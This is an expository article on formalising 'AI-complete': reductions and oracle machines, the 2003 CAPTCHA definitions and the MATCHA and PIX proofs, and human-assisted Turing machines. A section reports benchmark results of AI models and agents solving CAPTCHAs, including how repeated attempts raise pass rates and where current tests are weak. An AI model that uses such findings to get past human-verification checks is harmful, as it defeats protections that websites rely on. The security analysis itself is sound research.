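# Formal Definitions of AI-Completeness: Human Oracles, Reductions and the Case of Alignment

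## What do "oracle", "reduction" and "complete" mean, and where does "AI-complete" come from?

"AI-complete" is an informal term for a problem so hard that solving it would in effect mean building a machine with general human intelligence. Computer scientists coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The usual example is understanding natural language, because a program that could follow any text as well as an educated reader would seem to need most of that reader's knowledge of the world.

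"NP-complete" has an exact definition, but for a long time "AI-complete" had none. Since 2003, several researchers have tried to supply one, treating AI problems as problems that humans can solve. Some of their definitions let an abstract computer consult a human during a calculation. Theorists who study how people could supervise very capable AI systems have since adopted this idea. A related term, "alignment-complete", has also begun to circulate for problems whose solution would make AI systems safe and faithful in general. How much we can conclude from these labels depends on whether they meet complexity theory's requirements for completeness.

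### Decision problems, P and NP

A decision problem is a collection of questions of one form, each with the answer yes or no. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "is 91 prime?" is an instance of it. Formally, the problem is the set of inputs, written as strings of symbols, for which the right answer is yes. The definition doesn't specify how to find the answer, but it does require every instance to have a right answer, a requirement that is easy to overlook when the problems are about numbers.

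Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps. For an input of length 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second to perform n² steps and about forty trillion years to perform 2ⁿ steps. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

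A decision problem belongs to NP if every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is the clique problem. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some pairs of them, called edges. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair has an edge, and the problem asks whether a given graph contains a clique of size k. Given the right k vertices, an algorithm can check them with k(k−1)/2 look-ups, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer itself. Most researchers believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

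### Two kinds of reduction

A reduction is a method for solving one problem using a solver for another. The stricter kind, the many-one reduction, translates each instance of problem A into a single instance of problem B that has the same answer.

The independent set problem is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices with no edge between any two of them. Suppose a graph has vertices A, B, C and D, and its only edges are AB, AC and AD. To find out whether it has an independent set of size 3, we can turn the question into one about cliques by building the complement graph, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. The complement's edges are BC, BD and CD. They form a triangle, which is a clique of size 3, so B, C and D are an independent set in the original. This translation works for any graph, because a group of vertices has no edges in the original if and only if it has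 every possible edge in the complement. It is also fast, since it only needs to visit each pair of vertices once. A program that solves clique can therefore solve independent set with one call, and its answer needs no further processing.

A Turing reduction may call the solver many times, choose each question based on earlier answers, and use the answers in any way. Suppose the task is to find the largest independent set in the same graph, using a solver that answers only yes or no to clique questions. The reduction builds the complement and asks whether it has a clique of size 4. The answer is no, so it asks about size 3, and the answer is yes. It then deletes the vertices one at a time, asking after each deletion whether a clique of size 3 remains. One remains without A, so A stays out. None remains without B, so B goes back, and the same happens with C and D. After six questions, the remaining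 vertices B, C and D are the largest independent set. For a graph with n vertices, this method never needs more than 2n questions.

Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but a many-one reduction cannot reverse the oracle's answer. For example, a Turing reduction can decide whether a graph has no clique of size k by querying the oracle on whether it has one and reversing the answer. Nobody knows a polynomial-time many-one reduction from this reversed problem to clique. Finding one would prove that NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and few theorists expect that. A claim that one problem reduces to another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of reduction.

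### Oracle machines

The solver in a Turing reduction need not exist. Complexity theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers any instance of a given problem in one step. Alan Turing published the idea in 1939. His basic model of a computer, the Turing machine, is a control unit with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. An oracle machine adds a second tape and two special states, ASK and RESPONSE. The machine writes a question on the second tape and enters ASK. In a single step, the answer replaces the question and the machine continues in RESPONSE. The machine's running time includes the time spent writing the question but not whatever happens inside the oracle.

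An oracle may answer questions that no computer can. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A machine with an oracle for this problem can decide it for all ordinary programs, but not for machines with the same oracle. The definition doesn't specify how an oracle works, so a theorist can use a person as one. But the oracle must answer a fixed problem, in which every question the machine might write has a definite answer.

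Let Pᴬ be the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle for A, and NPᴬ the class of those whose yes answers such a machine can check. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every machine in it receives the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle A for which Pᴬ equals NPᴬ and another, B, for which Pᴮ and NPᴮ differ, so no argument that relativises can settle whether P equals NP. Facts about machines with oracles also do not automatically hold for machines without them. For example, interactive proofs, in which a limited checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover, cover exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If every machine receives the same randomly chosen oracle, however, the two classes differ with probability 1. Theorems about computations with a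 human oracle likewise may not hold when the oracle is removed.

### What a completeness claim needs

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A completeness claim must therefore specify the problem, the class and the kind of reduction allowed. Hardness alone is a weak requirement. For example, the problem of deciding whether programs stop is hard for NP but lies far outside it, so we learn little from it about what NP problems have in common.

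A completeness claim is informative only if the permitted reductions are weak compared with the class. If a reduction to an NP problem could take exponential time, it could solve the original instance itself and then output a known instance of the target problem with the same answer. Nearly every problem in NP would then be NP-complete.

Defining a class also doesn't guarantee that it has a complete problem. In 1982 Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which the class BPP has no complete problem. BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently using coin flips, with a small chance of error. Anyone who defines a class of "AI problems" still has to prove that some problem is complete for it.

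Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that NP has a complete problem, satisfiability, and Leonid Levin reached the same result independently in the Soviet Union. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of its variables. It is in NP because a setting that works is itself the short proof. It is also NP-hard, because any problem in NP can be reduced to it. Every such problem has, by definition, a polynomial-time checker, and the checker's run can be laid out as a table with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. The table has polynomially many entries, and a formula of polynomial size can describe it. One part of the formula forces the first row to contain the instance in question but leaves the cells that hold the proof free. Another part forces every row to follow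 from the row above, and a third forces the last row to end in acceptance. The formula can therefore be made true exactly when some proof makes the checker accept, which is exactly when the answer to the original instance is yes.

In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to prove 21 problems NP-complete, including clique. If satisfiability is hard for NP and reduces to a second problem, then the second problem is hard for NP too, so each new hardness proof needs only one reduction. Independent set is also NP-complete, because taking the complement graph reduces clique to it, and the same step reduces independent set to clique. Cook had stated his result using Turing reductions and Karp used many-one reductions, so textbooks still call the two kinds Cook reductions and Karp reductions.

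A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Suppose an algorithm solves clique in m³ steps on inputs of length m, and translating another NP problem into clique takes n² steps on inputs of length n. The translation can write at most n² symbols, so the clique algorithm finishes within (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. The same holds whatever the two powers are. Conversely, a proof that clique has no polynomial-time algorithm would rule one out for every NP-complete problem.

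### The word "AI-complete"

The earliest credit for the term "AI-complete" appears in a footnote in Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, an MIT study of computer models of international politics. Mallery wrote that because getting computers to understand text is AI-complete, a full solution may be quite distant. The footnote attributes the term to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT, and explains it by analogy to NP-completeness. An AI-complete problem is equivalent in difficulty to making computers as intelligent as people. Mallery gives no date for the coinage, but the term was in use by March 1987, when Erik Mueller, in his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, called daydreaming another AI-complete problem because a solution to any one problem in artificial intelligence would lead to solutions to all the others.

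Mueller had in mind a family of problems that all reduce to one another, which is close to the structure of the NP-complete problems, whereas Mallery compared each problem with a single one, general intelligence. A third definition reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, which added the term in March 1991. Its 1993 entry for *AI-complete* describes problems whose solution "presupposes" a solution to the strong AI problem, the building of a human-level intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". This definition requires only that the problem be at least as difficult as general intelligence, which corresponds to "hard" and not to "complete". The entry gives vision and natural language as examples and says that all attempts on them so far (1993) had failed because of the amount of context they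 seemed to need. The same sentence was still in the Jargon File ten years later, with the year changed to 2003.

Stuart Shapiro made the fullest case that particular problems are AI-complete. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence* for a specialist encyclopedia in the early 1990s and later revised it for a general encyclopedia of computer science. The revised article defines an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. It applies the label to natural language, learning, vision, robotics, and knowledge representation together with reasoning. Shapiro argues that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into words, and research has shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge.

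The argument shows that such a system would have to contain a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't establish its conclusion, because it gives no reduction, meaning a procedure for turning a problem of sight or movement into a question about text. The argument about vision is weaker still. Shapiro writes that interpreting an image requires general intelligence if we take "interpreting" broadly enough, but a sufficiently broad reading would make almost any task AI-complete. He also notes in the same article that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can be none for programs either. If so, "understanding natural language" has no set of instances with right answers, which means it is not yet a problem in the sense that complexity theory requires and cannot belong to any class of such problems.

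The informal term "AI-complete" had candidate problems but lacked the three ingredients of completeness. Nobody had fixed which problems count as AI problems, so there was no class. Nobody had specified which reductions were allowed either, so "equivalent" could mean anything from a mechanical translation to a hunch that the same insight would help with both problems. Without a class and a permitted kind of reduction, nobody could prove the third ingredient, that a given problem is both in the class and hard for it. In 2003, researchers working on the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs tried to define the class as the problems that a sufficient share of humans can mostly get right.

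Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete problem, and language models now translate routinely. That might show that translation never was AI-complete, that these models are most of the way to general intelligence, or that they handle only a restricted version of the task. The informal meaning of "AI-complete" is too vague to settle which is right. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, observe that despite attempts at a mathematical definition, people mostly use the term to mean that a problem is very difficult.

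### Alignment and the wish for a similar word

Speech researchers have borrowed the suffix, calling problems "ASR-complete" if they are as difficult as automatic speech recognition as a whole, again without a formal definition. In AI safety, people informally call a problem "alignment-complete" if solving it would yield a solution to the alignment problem as a whole. Alignment is the task of making an AI system act as the people it serves intend or would want. A minimal alignment target is a limited goal for a powerful system, such as doing one bounded task safely and accepting correction. Full value alignment means making a system act on everything those people value, including in situations that nobody foresaw.

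Researchers have two reasons to want the term "alignment-complete". First, if some narrow, well-specified problem were alignment-complete, a field short of time could concentrate on it, because a solution could be used to solve the other alignment problems, much as a fast algorithm for clique would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Second, the term could help researchers spot a flawed plan. A laboratory might plan to reach a minimal target first and then use the resulting system to help with the rest. If the minimal target were itself alignment-complete, the plan would have no easy first step, and it would be better to know this before building the system. Both arguments require a class of alignment problems and a rule for what counts as a reduction between them, which the informal term "AI-complete" lacked.

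## How does the CAPTCHA definition make "hard for AI" precise?

The need for a definition came from the web. In November 1999, the technology news site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and MIT students responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. To keep such programs out, a website needs a test that people pass, programs fail, and a computer can generate and grade.

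*Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished 1990s manuscript by the computer scientist Moni Naor, proposed that websites ask each user to solve a problem that humans find easy but the best known programs often fail to solve. It gave no formal definition of such a test. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues supplied one in *CAPTCHA* (2003). CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It replaces the Turing test's human judge, who tries to tell a person from a machine by conversation, with a program.

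The method comes from cryptography. Cryptographers rarely prove outright that nobody can break a cipher. They assume that some problem is infeasible, such as finding the prime factors of a 1,024-bit number, and prove that anyone who broke the cipher could also solve that problem. Von Ahn and colleagues replace factoring with an AI problem. They argue that it is impossible to prove outright that no program can pass a CAPTCHA, because the human brain, viewed as a mechanism, is itself a program that passes the test.

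### The definitions

A test V is a program that exchanges messages with a respondent and always ends by accepting or rejecting. The respondent's success over V is the probability that V accepts, taken over the random choices of both. V is **(α, β)-human executable** if at least a fraction α of the human population has success greater than β. For example, at least nine in ten people pass a (0.9, 0.95)-human executable test more than 95% of the time. Only measurement can establish that a test is human executable, and the result depends on who takes it, since colour-blind people may do badly on a test that relies on colour.

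An **AI problem** is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f gives each instance its correct answer. In the problem of reading distorted words, S contains the distorted pictures, D determines how often each one appears, and f returns the word. The definition also requires that some positive fraction of humans, however small, answer correctly with probability greater than δ on an instance drawn from D.

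The function f gives every instance a right answer, as complexity theory requires. In von Ahn and colleagues' examples, that answer also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The program that makes the puzzle starts from a word or picture and then distorts it, so the answer is fixed before any person sees the puzzle. Humans only show that the task is possible. The distribution D makes hardness a claim about typical instances. A program can fail on some rare instances and still count as having solved the problem, whereas an algorithm for an NP-complete problem must be right on every instance.

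The definition sets no limit on how long a human may take, even if that means assuming that people live for hundreds of years. Taken literally, it is far too broad, because a person with enough patience and paper can follow any algorithm. Factoring large numbers would then count as an AI problem. The paper states that the definition should not be inspected "with a philosophical eye" and that more complex definitions could replace it without affecting the rest of the paper.

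An AI problem is **(δ, τ)-solved** if some program gives the correct answer with probability at least δ and runs for at most time τ on any instance. It is **(δ, τ)-hard** if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Hardness is a stronger claim when δ is smaller, because it then covers less accurate programs too.

The final definition calls a test V an **(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA** if it is (α, β)-human executable and there are a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem P and a program A such that, whenever a program B has success greater than η over V, the combination of A and B, written Aᴮ, is a (δ, τ) solution to P. This is a Turing reduction with B as the oracle, except that the running time of Aᴮ includes B's. The definition does not require β to exceed η, so a test can satisfy it even if people do no better than a program with success η.

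V's code must also be public, with only the random choices in each run hidden. Suppose a test shows a paragraph that comes either from a secret book or from a program, and asks whether it makes sense. Such a test might have separated people from programs in 2003, but it is not a CAPTCHA under the definition, because a program with access to the book could pass it without any advance in AI.

### MATCHA

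The simplest test that meets the definition shows the respondent a distorted image and asks them to find the original in a collection. It would be a valid CAPTCHA but tiresome, because a person might have to search the whole collection. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore designed MATCHA, a game that asks only whether two images match.

MATCHA has a public collection of images and a public set of distortions that leave the images easy for people to recognize. In each round the verifier picks a distortion at random and flips a fair coin. It shows an image beside a distorted copy of the same image on heads, or of a different image on tails. The respondent has a fixed time to answer "same" or "different". If the pair matches, "same" passes the test and "different" fails it. If the pair doesn't match, "same" fails the test and "different" leads to a new round.

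A program that always answers "same" passes half the time, because the first coin flip decides the result. One that always answers "different" never passes, because the verifier eventually shows it a matching pair. One that answers by flipping its own fair coin passes a third of the time.

The underlying AI problem, P1, is to find the original image when given only the distorted one. Lemma 1 of the paper states that any program with success at least η at MATCHA can be used to solve P1 with probability at least

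η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)),

at a cost of n times the running time.

For the proof, let B be a program that passes MATCHA with probability σ, where σ is at least η. Let a be the probability that B misses a match, by answering "different" to a matching pair, and let b be the probability that B reports a false match, by answering "same" to a pair that doesn't match. Write R for the probability that B fails the test. Half the time the pair matches, and B fails with probability a. Half the time it doesn't, and then B either fails at once, with probability b, or starts again with the same chance R of failing as before. So

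R = a/2 + (b + (1 − b)R)/2, which gives R = (a + b)/(1 + b).

This quantity is at least a and at least b/2. Since R equals 1 − σ, B detects a match with probability at least σ, and its rate of false matches is at most 2(1 − σ).

The reduction pairs a distorted image with each of the n originals and gives each pair to B. It lists the originals for which B answers "same" and picks one at random, or picks any original if the list is empty. The list contains the true original with probability at least σ. B's rate of false matches is at most 2(1 − σ), so the list contains at most 2n(1 − σ) wrong images on average. A random pick from a list of average size at most 1 + 2n(1 − σ) finds the true original with probability at least σ/(1 + 2n(1 − σ)). This bound rises with σ, so it is at least the value in the lemma.

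The printed proof has two errors, but the result still holds. First, it describes the function 1/x as concave, but the function is convex, as the step requires. Second, it treats the size of the pile as independent of whether the original is on it. A program might make most of its false matches on the same images where it finds the true one, and the pile would then be larger when it contains the original. The lemma's other estimates are loose enough to cover this error when σ is at least one half. When σ is below one half, the lemma guarantees less than blind guessing achieves, so it still holds.

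### The numbers for a hundred images

With n = 100, guessing finds the right image one time in a hundred. A program that passes MATCHA with probability 0.99 has a false-match rate of at most 0.02, so the pile holds the right image and about two wrong ones. The lemma guarantees a success probability of 0.99/(1 + 200 × 0.01) = 0.99/3 = 0.33, which is 33 times better than guessing. An exact calculation for the same reduction gives at least one half.

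The guarantee falls quickly as success at MATCHA drops. Success of 0.9 guarantees only 0.9/21, or about 0.043. At 0.67 the guarantee is 0.01, no better than guessing, and at 0.5 it is 0.5/101, or about 0.005. The guarantee should be this weak at 0.5, because a program that always answers "same" reaches that score without looking at the images, and no valid reduction could extract anything useful from such a program.

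Theorem 1 turns the lemma round. It states that if P1 is (δ, τn)-hard, where τ is the time limit of the game, and people can play MATCHA well enough, then MATCHA is a CAPTCHA with a particular threshold η. Solving the lemma's formula for η gives

η = δ(1 + 2n) / (1 + 2nδ).

The paper's theorem gives the threshold as (2 − n)δ/(2δ − n), which differs from the lemma's and cannot be right. For n = 100 and δ = 0.33, the lemma's threshold is 0.99, but the theorem's is about 0.33. A program that always answers "same" has success 0.5, which is above 0.33, so the theorem would turn it into a program that identifies a third of all distorted images. Using the lemma's threshold in the theorem fixes the error.

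The corrected threshold gives a much weaker guarantee than the printed one. If people pass MATCHA 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.99 does not rule out a program that matches them without solving P1. To bring the threshold below 0.95 with a hundred images, we have to assume that no current program can identify the original even 8.6% of the time. With ten thousand images, the figure drops to about 0.1%.

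### PIX

Von Ahn and colleagues call MATCHA "somewhat impractical", and websites instead used their second design, PIX. PIX shows a distorted image and asks for a label, such as the word or animal in the picture. In Animal-PIX, the respondent chooses among twenty animals. Yahoo and Hotmail were already running versions of PIX in 2003.

The corresponding AI problem, P2, is to label a distorted image correctly. A program that solves P1 also solves P2, because it can look up the label once it has the original image. By Theorem 2, if P2 is (δ, τ)-hard and people can do the test, then PIX is a CAPTCHA with η = δ. The reduction is trivial because the test consists of instances of P2, so the theorem gives a website no reason to trust PIX beyond the assumption that the labelling is hard. MATCHA's reduction, by contrast, shows that a yes-or-no game can be hard because a problem that looks quite different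 is hard.

### Widening the gap by repetition

Repeating a CAPTCHA can widen any gap β − η between the success rates of people and programs, however small. The verifier gives the test m times in a row, with fresh random choices, and accepts only respondents who pass more than k times. For any ε > 0, there are values of m and k for which people pass the whole series with probability at least 1 − ε and programs pass with probability at most ε unless someone has solved the underlying AI problem. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to ln(1/ε)/(β − η)².

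Suppose people pass a single test 90% of the time and the best program passes 50% of the time. To keep the chances of rejecting a person and accepting the program both below 1%, a website needs 25 tests and a passing score of 19. If the program passes a single test 80% of the time, the website needs well over 200 tests. The condition that von Ahn and colleagues print for finding the smallest number of tests, m, has one inequality reversed. It should require the program to pass the series with probability at most ε, but it requires the program to fail with probability at most ε.

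They compare repetition to raising a security parameter, the number that sets the strength of a cipher, but acknowledge that the comparison is only partly apt. If an attacker learns to factor 1,024-bit numbers, users can switch to 2,048-bit numbers. Honest users then need modestly more computing, while the attacker's work, as far as anyone knows, grows enormously. Repeating a CAPTCHA m times multiplies the work of both the person and the program by m, and changes only how reliably the series tells them apart. Repetition therefore helps only while people do better than programs. An AI problem in this sense has no equivalent of key length that the designer can raise to make each instance harder for programs while keeping it easy for people.

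### A hardness that expires

Under the 2003 definition, an AI problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The same triple (S, D, f) can therefore be hard in 2003 and not hard in 2026. Since a CAPTCHA needs a hard AI problem behind it, a test can also stop being a CAPTCHA. The reduction still holds when this happens, because anyone who passes MATCHA often enough can undo the distortions, but there is no longer the same reason to think that nobody can.

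The word "current" would be hard to remove from the definition. On the mechanistic view, the human brain is already a program that solves the problem. If the set of instances is finite, a program containing a table of all the answers also exists, though the time limit τ may rule it out when the table is large. The claim that no program exists would therefore be false or very hard to defend, whereas people can check the claim that nobody has written one yet.

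Von Ahn and colleagues defend the appeal to consensus by noting that cryptography also relies on it. Nobody has proved that 1,024-bit numbers are hard to factor, and in 2003 two cryptographers had already proposed a machine, costing about ten million dollars, that might factor them. They concede that the case for AI problems is weaker, because many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. But a short-lived assumption is less of a problem for a CAPTCHA than for a cipher, because encrypted messages may have to stay secret for years, while a CAPTCHA only has to work for the minute someone takes to answer it. If a program later learns to solve the puzzle, the website can switch to another one, and the tests people have already taken are unaffected.

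The defence is reasonable for security, but it makes the definition less useful for deciding which problems are as hard as intelligence itself. A problem may resist current programs because it is deep or because few people have tried it, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases. The clause about the AI community's agreement is meant to exclude neglected problems, but gives no rule for establishing that agreement.

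### Hard, but not complete

The 2003 definition calls an AI problem (δ, τ)-hard if nobody has solved it, whereas hardness in complexity theory requires reductions from a whole class of problems. Each reduction in the paper runs from one AI problem to one test. MATCHA's lemma covers a single collection of images with a single set of distortions, and a program that undoes those distortions may fail on others. No theorem connects image recognition with understanding a story or planning a journey.

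The paper supplies a class and an exact kind of reduction, both of which the informal term "AI-complete" lacked. The class consists of all the triples that meet the condition about humans, and the reduction has probabilities and running times attached. The paper doesn't contain, or claim to contain, a problem to which all the others in the class reduce. Von Ahn and colleagues write that they are trying to capture only some problems that researchers would agree are hard, not every problem that falls under artificial intelligence. They also note that some hard AI problems can't be used for CAPTCHAs, because a program has to be able to generate the instances together with their answers. Text understanding was their main example of a field in which they could not yet do this.

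### Has the "win-win" held?

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not it is broken. If no program can pass it, websites can use it to tell people from programs, and if a program does pass it, someone has solved a useful AI problem. They hoped that CAPTCHAs would lead security researchers to advance AI. By 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues regarded it as significant progress in text recognition generally, although nobody had proved that passing Yahoo's test required such progress.

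Some AI models can now solve distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten families of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, and four of the models transcribed every distorted text correctly. Breaking this test did mean solving the underlying AI problem, since the problem was reading distorted words. The promise was that breaking the tests would improve machine reading, but the four are general-purpose models, so machine reading seems to have improved first, which then made the tests solvable.

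Results on other puzzles are mixed. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) contains 20 types of interactive puzzle. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on images from Google's reCAPTCHA and on new puzzles about rotation and perspective. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 27 types of puzzle, such as counting holes, folding boxes and following moving shapes, designed to defeat AI agents. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives people and programs the same 4,000 puzzles through the same interface. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on several of these collections for UI-Venus-2, an AI agent specialised in operating screens.

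| Puzzles | Tested by | Humans | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 interactive types | *Open CaptchaWorld*, May 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| reCAPTCHA images | Kharlamova and colleagues, October 2025 | 86.4% | 55.3% |
| Spatial puzzles | Kharlamova and colleagues, October 2025 | 89.5% | 31.0% |
| The same spatial puzzles | *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, September 2026 | not tested | 48.6% |
| 27 newly designed types | Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% |
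| 15 of those 27 types | *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, September 2026 | not tested | 54.5% |
| 20 types, 4,000 puzzles | Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | 94.1% | 71.7% |

The human figures are less reliable than they appear. The definition depends on the share of the population that passes with a given probability, but these studies report averages over small groups. Zhang and colleagues relied on two people. Kharlamova and colleagues report a human score of 89.5% on a 70-puzzle sample of their spatial set, but 99.8% in a table comparing the set with other collections.

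Most of the programs' scores fall between the two outcomes of the win-win. A program that solves 71.7% of puzzles where people solve 94.1% hasn't matched human performance, yet the puzzles no longer protect a website that accepts a single correct answer. In theory, the website could restore the protection by setting more puzzles, but it would need more than fifty in a row to keep both kinds of error below 1%. At 31 seconds each, the average time that Liu and colleagues measured for people on their own puzzles, that would take close to half an hour. A website could do better by using only the types of puzzle where the gap between people and programs is widest. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, four of the 20 types account for about three-fifths of the difference between people and the best program.

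Websites often allow several attempts, the opposite of what the theory recommends. If the attempts are independent, a program that solves 43.5% of single challenges has about a 94% chance of solving at least one in five. *Robot Visions* (2026), which makes this calculation, also reports that a program passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions.

The results also show why the word "current" matters in the definition. The best score on the spatial puzzles rose from 31.0% to 48.6% in eleven months. Scores on the puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed rose from 5.9% to 54.5% in seven months, but the comparison is imperfect because the later test left out 12 of the 27 types and the higher score belongs to a specialised agent. The best general-purpose model in that test reached 20.4%. The initial gap between people and models was also partly due to how the puzzles were chosen. Liu and colleagues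 kept a type of puzzle only if one model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. The remaining puzzles therefore exposed the weak points of models available at the time, which satisfies the 2003 definition but doesn't show that the puzzles require anything like general intelligence.

An unbroken CAPTCHA is also weaker evidence that the underlying AI problem is unsolved than the win-win suggests. The reduction shows only that a program that passes the test can be used to solve the problem, so a program that could solve the problem can still fail the test. Zhang and colleagues found that one small model averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit the answer automatically, but at most 0.5% on each of the sixteen that require a button press, mainly because it seldom got as far as pressing the button. Results also vary with the setting. Claude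 Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on the basic tasks of Song and colleagues, but between 2.8% and 25.9% on the five collections in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*.

Designers are now moving towards tests that examine how the respondent arrived at the answer. Song and colleagues built versions of their puzzles that accept a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags is consistent with solving the puzzle as intended. On the eight puzzle families with such versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. The main results include no human baseline, so readers cannot tell from them how large the gap between people and models is. These tests also fit the 2003 scheme poorly. Many different sequences of clicks are acceptable, so no function f gives each instance its one correct answer, and no reduction connects the record of clicks to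 an AI problem. A program could break such a test by learning to move a cursor as people do, without solving anything that counts as an AI problem under the definition.

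## What changes when a Turing machine can ask a human?

In the 2003 definition, people serve only as evidence that a task is possible, and programs do all the computing. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, included the person in the model of computation. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an oracle machine that sends its questions to a human, and they count the human's work separately from the machine's. They wanted to classify the problems that AI researchers regard as hard, and argued that their scheme would allow progress to be measured across the whole field, whereas researchers had measured each problem in its own units.

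The machine consults the human whenever it reaches a step it cannot do itself. Suppose the task is to find the photographs of dogs among 1,000 files. The machine can compare the files, set aside 400 exact duplicates, and ask about each of the remaining 600. An ordinary oracle machine's running time would include 600 steps for the questions but nothing for the work of answering them. For a human-assisted machine, the 600 answers are also counted, separately from the machine's own steps.

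### Four versions of the human

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy (2012) writes Shahaf and Amir's four versions of the human in formal notation. In each version, H is a set of languages that the human can decide. A language here is a decision problem, written as the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. For example, the language of dog photographs is the set of all files that show a dog.

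In the simplest version, the human decides any of these languages in constant time, however long or difficult the question. This is too generous for the same reason as the 2003 definition, which also left out how long people take. H could contain every decidable problem, and the machine would solve each one by copying out the input and waiting for a single answer.

The second version pairs each language L with a function f, where f(|x|) is the time the human takes to decide whether a string x of length |x| belongs to L. This function distinguishes problems people solve well from those they could solve only in principle. For example, a person might recognise a dog equally fast in a small image file and a large one, take time proportional to the length of a page to check its spelling, and need centuries to factor a long number.

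The third version pairs each language with a probability p that the human's answer is right. The fourth pairs each language with a utility function that represents the effect of a reward, because people do better on paid tasks. This matters for services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to answer questions that are difficult for programs. Real respondents are slow and fallible and need payment, but each version adds only one of these complications.

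### Counting human and machine effort

*Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017), citing Shahaf and Amir among others, describes the resulting measure of an algorithm as a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩. Φ_H is the number of questions the algorithm asks the human, as a function of the input, and Φ_M is the machine's running time. The complexity of a problem is the smallest such pair over all correct algorithms. Theorists usually give both entries in O-notation, where O(n) means at most some fixed multiple of n for large n, and O(1) means at most some fixed number.

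*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) illustrates the trade-off between the two entries with an example from Shahaf and Amir. A program receives n numbers and must label each one 1 if it exceeds a threshold w, and 0 otherwise. The program does not know w, but a human can label any number correctly. Without the human, the program can only guess a threshold. It could instead ask the human about every number, which takes n questions and gets every label right.

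A third method sorts the numbers, which takes about n log n steps, and asks the human about the middle one. If the answer is 1, every larger number is also a 1, and if it is 0, every smaller number is also a 0. Each answer roughly halves the numbers left to label, so 1,000 numbers need at most ten questions. No method can guarantee the right labels with nine, because the threshold can fall in 1,001 places among the sorted numbers and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases.

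The pair is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ for the method that asks about everything and ⟨O(log n), O(n log n)⟩ for the method that sorts first. Neither is smaller in both entries, so no single pair is "the smallest cost" until someone decides how many machine steps a human answer is worth. Sorting first is the easy choice here. With 1,000 numbers and two seconds per answer, asking about everything takes the human about 33 minutes, while sorting first takes the human 20 seconds and the computer a fraction of a second.

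The saving depends on the human making no mistakes. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten answers are right only about 35% of the time, and one early error sends the search into the wrong half of the list. Putting each question to five people and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, but requires 50 answers instead of ten. Majorities help only if the errors are independent, and the third version of the model attaches p to a whole language, not to each question in it. If everyone misjudges the same tenth of the cases, each person is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote is no more accurate than one person.

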